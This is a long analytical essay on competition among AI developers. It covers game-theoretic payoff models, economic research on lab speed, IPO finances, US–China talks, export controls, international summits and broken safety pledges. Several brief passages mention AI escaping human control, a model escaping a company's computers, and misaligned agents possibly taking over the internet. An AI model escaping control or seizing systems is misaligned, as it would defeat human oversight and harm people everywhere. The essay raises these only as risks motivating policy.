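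### Two kinds of dilemma

Axios and Martin both describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, which is more hopeful, each side prefers to be careful, but only if it expects the other to be careful too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races between states as both kinds of game.

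The difference matters because trust can solve an assurance game and cannot solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer's payoffs are as follows, with invented numbers:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the developer assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Being careful is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% will race, because racing is worth 2.6 to it and being careful only 2.4, even though it prefers mutual care to any other outcome and thinks its rival will probably be careful.

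Now suppose that being careful alone has a payoff of 1 instead of 0, perhaps because some customers stay loyal. Being careful is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. This is at least p + 2 when p is 1/2 or more, so the developer needs less trust. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), which simulates players in a stag hunt with these payoffs, says that misreading the other player's intentions matters less in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner.

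If racing against a careful rival pays 5, trust no longer helps, because racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Trust stops helping once the payoff for racing against a careful rival reaches 4, the same as the payoff for cooperating with it. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the same switch in a game where mutual cooperation pays 3 and the payoff for cheating a cooperator rises to 3.

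People who disagree about the AI race often disagree about this payoff. Those who expect the winner to take most of the market or gain lasting power think it is large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts it lower, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing, that haste also endangers the racer, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead even rival states to a moratorium. AI Impacts, a research group, compares AI developers to cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates. If the horse may be full of enemy soldiers, seeing other cities bring theirs in is not a good reason to hurry. But the comparison assumes that each city suffers only from its own horse. If one company's AI could harm everyone, a company that stays out of the race is still exposed to the danger and gives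 up the prize.

### When the game repeats

Developers make decisions about safety repeatedly, so racing today may hurt a company later. In the version where racing against a careful rival is worth 5, suppose that both companies start out careful and that each will race forever once the other has raced. Let δ be how much a company values the next round relative to this one. It is below 1 because companies are impatient and there may be no next round.

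A company that stays careful gets 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. A company that cheats gets 5 now and 2 in every later round, worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Cheating gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in each later round, so even a fairly impatient company should stay careful. This restraint doesn't require a law, but each company must be able to see when the other has cheated and must expect to be able to retaliate.

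A decisive lead removes the second of these. Suppose that racing alone for one round gives the cheat, with probability q, a lead that its rival can never close. The cheat then gets 5 in every later round. Otherwise it faces retaliation and gets 2, as before. The patience δ needed to sustain restraint rises from 1/3 to 1/(3(1 − q)), which is 2/3 when q = 1/2. When q is 2/3 or higher, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheat expects an average of at least 4 in each later round, as much as an honest company gets, and also keeps the extra 1 from the first round.

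Recursive self-improvement worries people who think about cooperation partly because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. The companies would then in effect be playing a game with only one round. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that single-round examples generally make people too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. But they thought very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

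### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues wrote the choice in general terms. Call the payoff a if both companies are careful, b for being careful alone, c for racing against a careful rival, and d if both race. A company should be careful if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. They drew five conditions from this inequality, each of which makes cooperation more attractive. In the first example above, where the payoffs are 4, 0, 3 and 2, improving any one of the four payoffs by a single point has the same effect on the threshold:

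| Condition | Change in the example | Trust needed | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Still 2/3, but easier to reach | Companies are open about their plans and actions |
| Shared upside | Mutual care pays 5, not 4 | 1/2 | Customers pay more for safe AI |
| Low exposure | Care alone pays 1, not 0 | 1/2 | Customers stay with a careful company that falls behind |
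| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival pays 2, not 3 | 1/2 | Courts or regulators penalise cutting corners |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing pays 1, not 2 | 1/2 | Companies recognise how dangerous a race would be |

Trust tends to reinforce itself, because a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to do the same. Distrust spreads in the same way. Cooperation is harder when two companies are close competitors, because each has more to gain by abandoning it.

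Companies in other industries, such as drug makers, also want to reach the market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which already penalize drug companies for unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker on AI companies. Customers can't easily judge whether a complicated model is safe, and sometimes the company can't either. Many of the people harmed would not be customers. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed anything a company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would have little effect on the worst risks.

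Their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this but intended it as a worst case, and they warned that treating companies this way could help make it true. They also acknowledged that being first is not always an advantage, because a later company can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found both effects in a model of when companies deploy AI. Companies release too early when being first is an advantage, but in other circumstances they wait too long because each hopes to learn from another's experiment.

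### Newer models and experiments

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of AI labs' hurry comes from competition. A lab in his model has two bad reasons to go fast. Arriving first wins it more of the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates, since a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. Gan used an illustration from the AI Futures Project in which three companies at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule fixed every lab's research effort at the level best for the labs as a group, the same progress would take 69 months in the model, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

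Removing the contest for first place would alone close more than nine-tenths of that gap, or 69% of it if the danger at full speed were 25%. These figures are at the high end, because the share is smaller if the other cause is removed first. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, but no strength produces that choice if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. His results are better evidence that a common rule could make a very large difference than of exactly how large it would be.

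In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the coordinated pace on its own, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule for everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a somewhat more hopeful result. In its model, as UChicago News explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. The two results are compatible, because in both models rivals can respond to restraint by slowing down. But a voluntary pledge may not be convincing enough to have this effect.

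Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find, as in the 2013 model, that more competitors mean more danger, because each company moves resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. An executive who warns about AI while building it may therefore be sincere. He may want a rule that slows everyone and still find it rational to race until there is one. Competition isn't always the main problem in this model, though. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer.

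*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can sustain a safe pace, and both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can last. This middle range is close to an assurance game because both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down.

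In one example from the model, a leader slows until its rival catches up and then finds that the rival never meant to stop. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Even this loss of about 1.5% is enough to make a purely self-interested firm race. Faster safety research makes the safe outcome easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capability possibly could. Firms in the model agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real companies disagree, and one that thinks the risk is low may race even against a rival it trusts completely.

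Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict the older model on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain in the middle range when firms hide their internal models for longer before release, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone notices. The difference comes mostly from timing. In the older model, teams choose only once, so they can't use information to punish anybody, only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. In the newer one, firms keep watching each other and can make restraint conditional on what they see. Frontier developers release models every few months, so the newer result is probably the better guide to them. Gan goes further and finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. He adds that real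 labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

People also take unsafe shortcuts in a race when only an experimental prize is at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up more than 300 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but it increased the chance of a setback after winning, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

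Players in the 90% group often chose the unsafe option, about as often as players in the 60% group. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe, and tended to take more risks when behind than when ahead. This fits the idea that sincerely cautious people take more risks under pressure from a rival. But the researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves in advance, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with frontier language models as the players and adds versions with more than two companies. It finds that the models settle on more extreme policies than people do, so they are doubtful substitutes for human executives in this kind of research.

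### Money and the stock market

Investors have put a price on the prize that these models treat abstractly. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had reduced its own target valuation to $1.25 trillion. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. According to Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, the company was also losing more than $80 billion this year and planned investments that it admitted might look "irresponsibly large at first glance".

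A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 33 times annual revenue when revenue is $11.5 billion a quarter. Investors who buy at that price are counting on much more growth. A company that slowed down alone would risk that growth while it still had enormous bills to pay. If all the companies slowed together, the financial damage might be much smaller, because each could keep selling its existing models and use some of its research computers to serve customers.

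Technology stocks fell in September 2026 after Amodei called for slower progress and other AI leaders backed him. The Nasdaq lost 1% on the next trading day (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell 3.3%, and Micron, which makes memory, fell about 5% (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had only slight early falls (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026). Suppliers' shares seem to have fallen more than those of the large companies that buy from them, which suggests that investors mainly feared lower spending on chips and data centres.

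These falls were modest, but the money at stake extends well beyond the AI companies. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, and Martin cited a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year. Governments as well as shareholders therefore have a reason to dislike a slowdown.

Investors did not abandon Anthropic over its chief executive's warning. In November it expected to sell shares at $70 to $78 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*), and it eventually got $83. Investors may have approved of its caution or doubted that it would slow down. Google and Nvidia were among those that agreed in advance to buy shares. Google competes with Anthropic but now also profits from its success, which should reduce enmity in the 2013 model's sense. Nvidia profits when every developer buys more chips,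 so its stake does not discourage haste.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues instead that a leading company can use market forces to make the rest of the industry safer, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says good researchers want to work for a responsible company. When Anthropic hires someone who joined because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to hold every company to a higher standard.

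On this view, a cautious company should stay at the frontier, because if it drops out it can no longer compete for recruits or set an example. Its influence doesn't depend on a regulator, a treaty or any other formal agreement, and Amodei thinks people underestimate it because it is so decentralised. He doesn't deny that commercial competition also weakens safety, but he says the pressure to improve safety is strong enough to counteract this. He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

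In the payoff example, recruits and customers who reward caution raise the value of being careful alone. If they raise it from 0 to 1, a developer needs less trust in its rival. If they raise it above 2, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the dilemma disappears. The theory could therefore be right in principle, and the dispute is over how large the reward is.

The evidence for a large reward is thin. Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand and plausible, but he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Employees clearly have some influence. 凤凰网 reported that industry leaders spoke up in September after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic because he feared that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. This supports the idea that staff care about safety, but it hardly shows that they were satisfied with the company that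 sounded most committed to it. Anthropic's growth shows that a company can constantly talk about danger and still sell a lot of AI, but customers may have come for the quality of its models rather than for safety.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communications scholar Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Martin reported that Altman, by contrast, said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Karpf's criticism is a little too quick, because a company that believes in the race to the top has a principled reason to raise money and stay in front. But a company that only wanted to win would do the same, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by their fundraising. Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but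 also speeds up the whole field.

The race to the top probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing test results or adding a safeguard against misuse. A rival can copy these without falling behind. But a developer that slows down risks losing customers, most of whom want the most capable model they can get, and researchers, many of whom want to work on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, but wrote that limits on the speed of progress would need coordination between companies and, in some cases, help from governments. By November he was proposing that the law set these limits.

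## Why have governments not set up joint oversight?

Amodei's September 2026 plan includes outside evaluators inside each AI company and limits agreed among democracies. Because an American law could slow every AI company in the United States and leave Chinese companies free to carry on, he also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Until that coordination is in place, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China.

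### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei wrote that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself, and added that without a lead there would be a racing dynamic. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions.

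Suppose American developers are L months ahead and Chinese developers keep to their usual pace. If the Americans work at a fraction r of full speed, they lose 1 − r months of lead every month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − r) months. With a seven-month lead, they could work at half speed for 14 months or stop completely for seven. However they spread out the slowdown, they will be seven months behind their original schedule when the lead runs out.

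Seven months is a realistic figure for the American lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese models are still some months behind. Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. A seven-month lead would cover a little over half of the first year. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a wider lead, so his third step is more important to the plan than he suggests.

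Nobody knows the size of the lead precisely, because comparisons of released models leave out the models that each side has not released. According to Amodei, progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026, so a seven-month lead now represents more progress than it did in 2024. A cautious government would probably plan for the low end of the range, four months, which is not long for a research programme.

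The lead in computing power may last longer. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier models, that democracies have a substantial lead in it, and that their main task is to avoid squandering that lead. If AI takes over most AI research, the number of chips may matter more than the number of good researchers, and the US could pull further ahead, which would give it more time to work on safety. But to gain that time, its companies would have to keep pursuing recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei most wants to slow.

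### Objections to the argument

The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, which is probably wrong. Chinese developers can learn from American research and train their models on the output of American ones, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. If they fell to three-quarters speed when the Americans went to half speed, the American lead would last 28 months and allow 14 months of delay, twice as much as in the original calculation. In Gan's economic model, rivals also slow down when one lab does, though by less. The size of this effect is unknown, and it should shrink as Chinese developers get closer to the frontier and have less to copy.

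Amodei also treats losing the lead as a limit on slowing down, when it should be weighed against the danger of haste. An American AI that escaped human control could do as much harm as a Chinese one. A government that thought haste carried a large risk of catastrophe might reasonably accept falling a month or two behind, while one that thought the risk was tiny would not want to give up any of its lead. People can therefore agree on the length of the lead and still disagree about how much of it to give up by slowing down.

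The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the effort to stay ahead, arguing that America's aggressive approach to China risks causing a conflict between the two countries and upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety. If so, a policy that adds a few months to the US lead could prevent an agreement that would have provided much more time. Still, it is easy to see why officials prefer a fairly certain advantage to an uncertain agreement.

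David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, attacked Amodei's plan. Berkowitz reported that Sacks and others spent the day the essay appeared arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries who don't share these safety concerns catch up. Amodei accepts most of this reasoning, but he would use up the lead over those adversaries on safety work, while Sacks would keep it.

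Sacks then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. His dare fits badly with his main argument, because companies that accepted it would help China catch up. Refusing it would also prove less than he suggests, since even a sincere company may want a rule for everyone before it slows down.

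### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). American officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

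Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been more willing to talk. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that he was open to discussing "shared risks" before the September negotiations. But he also regards the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models that he says hackers are using in cyberattacks. His policy is roughly to cooperate on accidents and otherwise compete. He has not offered to slow down, and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the talks he described involve no commitment to do so.

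China's leaders talk more about safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that President Xi Jinping called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention the pace of development. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the "we'd-better-stop moment" that American executives were having. Xi's remarks are compatible with that, since a government can want both human control of AI and rapid development.

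China has also long argued that rules on AI should not hold back countries that are behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asserted every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers, a fairly clear reference to American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Officials said the organization would coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology, but they did not propose that it license or inspect developers. Its emphasis on access resembles that of the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described. The offer of access could attract many members, but it would do little to slow a training run in China or the US.

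### Chip export controls

Training frontier models requires very large numbers of advanced chips, most of them designed by American companies. US sales restrictions make it harder for Chinese developers to train the largest models, which protects the lead that American companies would use up if they slowed down. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200.

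Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about both, the export controls are working for now, but China is also becoming less dependent on US chips, so the US may have less to bargain with later.

The chip controls also make it harder to persuade China to accept an agreement. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A Chinese official who hears Americans call for joint restraint while they cut off more chips could reasonably suspect that they want to keep the US ahead. Anthropic supports both pacing and chip controls. The two policies are consistent, since chip controls create the lead that pacing uses, but together they give China little reason to join an agreement.

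Chips remain one of the hardest subjects between the two governments. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test an already fragile détente. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), consultant George Chen said progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. This is sensible if there is plenty of time, but Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet.

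### Summits and the United Nations

A government may stay out of an agreement because it expects others to cheat, or because it doesn't think the danger justifies the rules. One way to tell which is to ask whether it would sign if it could see into every data centre in the world. Amodei's limit would mostly disappear in that case, because he worries that Chinese projects would carry on while American ones slow. Trump's objection would probably remain, since he objects to the constraint itself. China's answer is harder to predict, because Xi has not publicly named any terms on which China would slow down.

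International meetings have so far placed no legal duty on any developer:

| Step | Governments that stayed out or objected | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | None of the main AI powers; the US, China and the EU all signed | A joint statement of concern, with no duties |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | China did not sign the ministers' statement | 16 companies made separate voluntary commitments |
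| Paris summit, February 2025 | The US and the UK did not sign | None |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Neither the US nor China; both endorsed the declaration | Voluntary cooperation only |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | The US voted against appointing the panel | None; experts report and governments talk |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Open only to the two countries | None directly |
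| Britain's proposed G20 compact | Not yet agreed | Would call for safety checks and incident reports |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but that agreement did not last. The organisers called the first meeting a "safety" summit, the Paris one an "action" summit and the New Delhi one an "impact" summit. As the names changed, the focus moved from catastrophe towards investment and access. Distrust doesn't explain this shift very well, because countries can't cheat on a statement that doesn't bind them.

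The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons, and a better system for detecting violations would have satisfied neither. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Anthropic was closer to the British position. It called for more focus and urgency, and wanted the next summit to concentrate on AI's risks, the economic upheaval AI would bring, and keeping democracies in the lead.

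The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise the evidence and may not prescribe policy, much like the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had suggested. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither deals with military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. Their objection was mainly about who should have authority over AI, and a government could raise it whether it thought the risk large or small. A respected panel might still narrow the disagreement about risk, but it cannot make companies show it their unreleased models.

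### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the official texts are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put it in November.

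ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026) reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems escalating. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

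Even with a channel between them, governments can share only what they know. If a model escapes from a company's computers and no national law requires the company to report it, officials may have nothing to pass on. Distrust also discourages reporting, because a government that reports an escape reveals how capable its country's models are and where their security failed. It will want to know what the other side will do with that information.

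Some Chinese commentators wanted the November talks to settle such details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, because later coordination would otherwise be impossible. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what the consequences for failing to report should be. The article also called for other countries to have a voice. California state senator Jerry McNerney told 玉渊谭天 that Washington might move slowly and that California could start building trust first.

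Bessent had more modest expectations for November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such an exchange could be useful, since a shared test would give both governments the same evidence about what a model can do, but it would not oblige any company to run the test. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first agenda item that could lead to a duty on developers, though each government would still have to write that duty into its own law.

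Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no such agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account doesn't include that phrase either. Even as Bessent described it, the agreement covers how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit what companies can train.

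It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks promised for November. Neither Bessent's remarks after the meeting nor the Chinese account mentions one, and on 24 November Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Britain's G20 compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety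 checks, and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

These proposals come closer to regulating developers than anything the summits or the US–China talks have produced. But G20 declarations create no duties under international law, so companies would have to comply only where governments passed their own laws. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments also wait for a common standard before legislating, the compact could delay the national laws needed to make companies comply with it.

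In early December the compact was still only a proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain is also less neutral than a broker ideally would be. Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the US during the same UN visit in which he promoted global rules (Stan, in *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026), so Chinese officials may distrust Britain as a broker. Trump rejects global rules whoever proposes them. Burnham could go ahead with a smaller group of willing countries. Their laws would reach Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but most other frontier developers are in the US or China.

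## Have developers kept their earlier voluntary promises?

Developers promised restraint well before the summits. Between 2018 and 2024 they promised to stop competing with a safer rival, to reserve computing power for safety research, to test and protect their models, and to stop work on any model they could not make safe. No law enforced these promises when the companies made them, so how well the companies had kept them by spring 2026 is fairly direct evidence of what developers do when little more than their reputation is at stake.

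### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

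OpenAI's promise to help a competitor win is unusual and very hard to enforce. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, how close the rival is to AGI, and which of them is ahead. The Charter also commits it to staying at the cutting edge, which gives it a reason never to conclude that it has fallen behind. The clause also seems to be written for a situation with a single leading project. If four companies were within a few months of each other and one started helping another, the other two would still be racing.

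There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. By spring 2026, Anthropic was arguably a candidate, since it was at the frontier and outside reviewers rated its safety practices above OpenAI's. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was no closer to AGI than OpenAI was, or that nobody could estimate the odds of reaching AGI in the next two years. So OpenAI has not clearly broken this promise, but keeping it has not yet required any action.

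It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles left it out. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. That is a reason to want several strong developers, which fits badly with helping one of them win. But in August OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the clause. A comparison by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, suggests that the clause also survived the company's restructuring. Because OpenAI has neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it, a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

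### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment for this research and disbanded it less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it anything close to the promised 20%, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

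The terms of OpenAI's 20% computing pledge to its safety team were vague from the start. Quartz reported that, according to one person, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. The second reading would require a quarter as much computing power. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That is well below even 5%, though the percentages may not refer to the same total. For example, if OpenAI's stock of chips had doubled since July 2023, a fifth of the old stock would be a tenth of the new one.

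OpenAI later described the pledge as one to AI safety in general, which would let it count the work of other teams. Outsiders could check this only if they knew how OpenAI divides up its computers. But it is hard to see why its leaders would keep refusing the Superalignment team's requests if they were trying to reach 20%. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke this promise. The case is especially informative because keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with fewer chips to train and run its products.

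### The White House commitments

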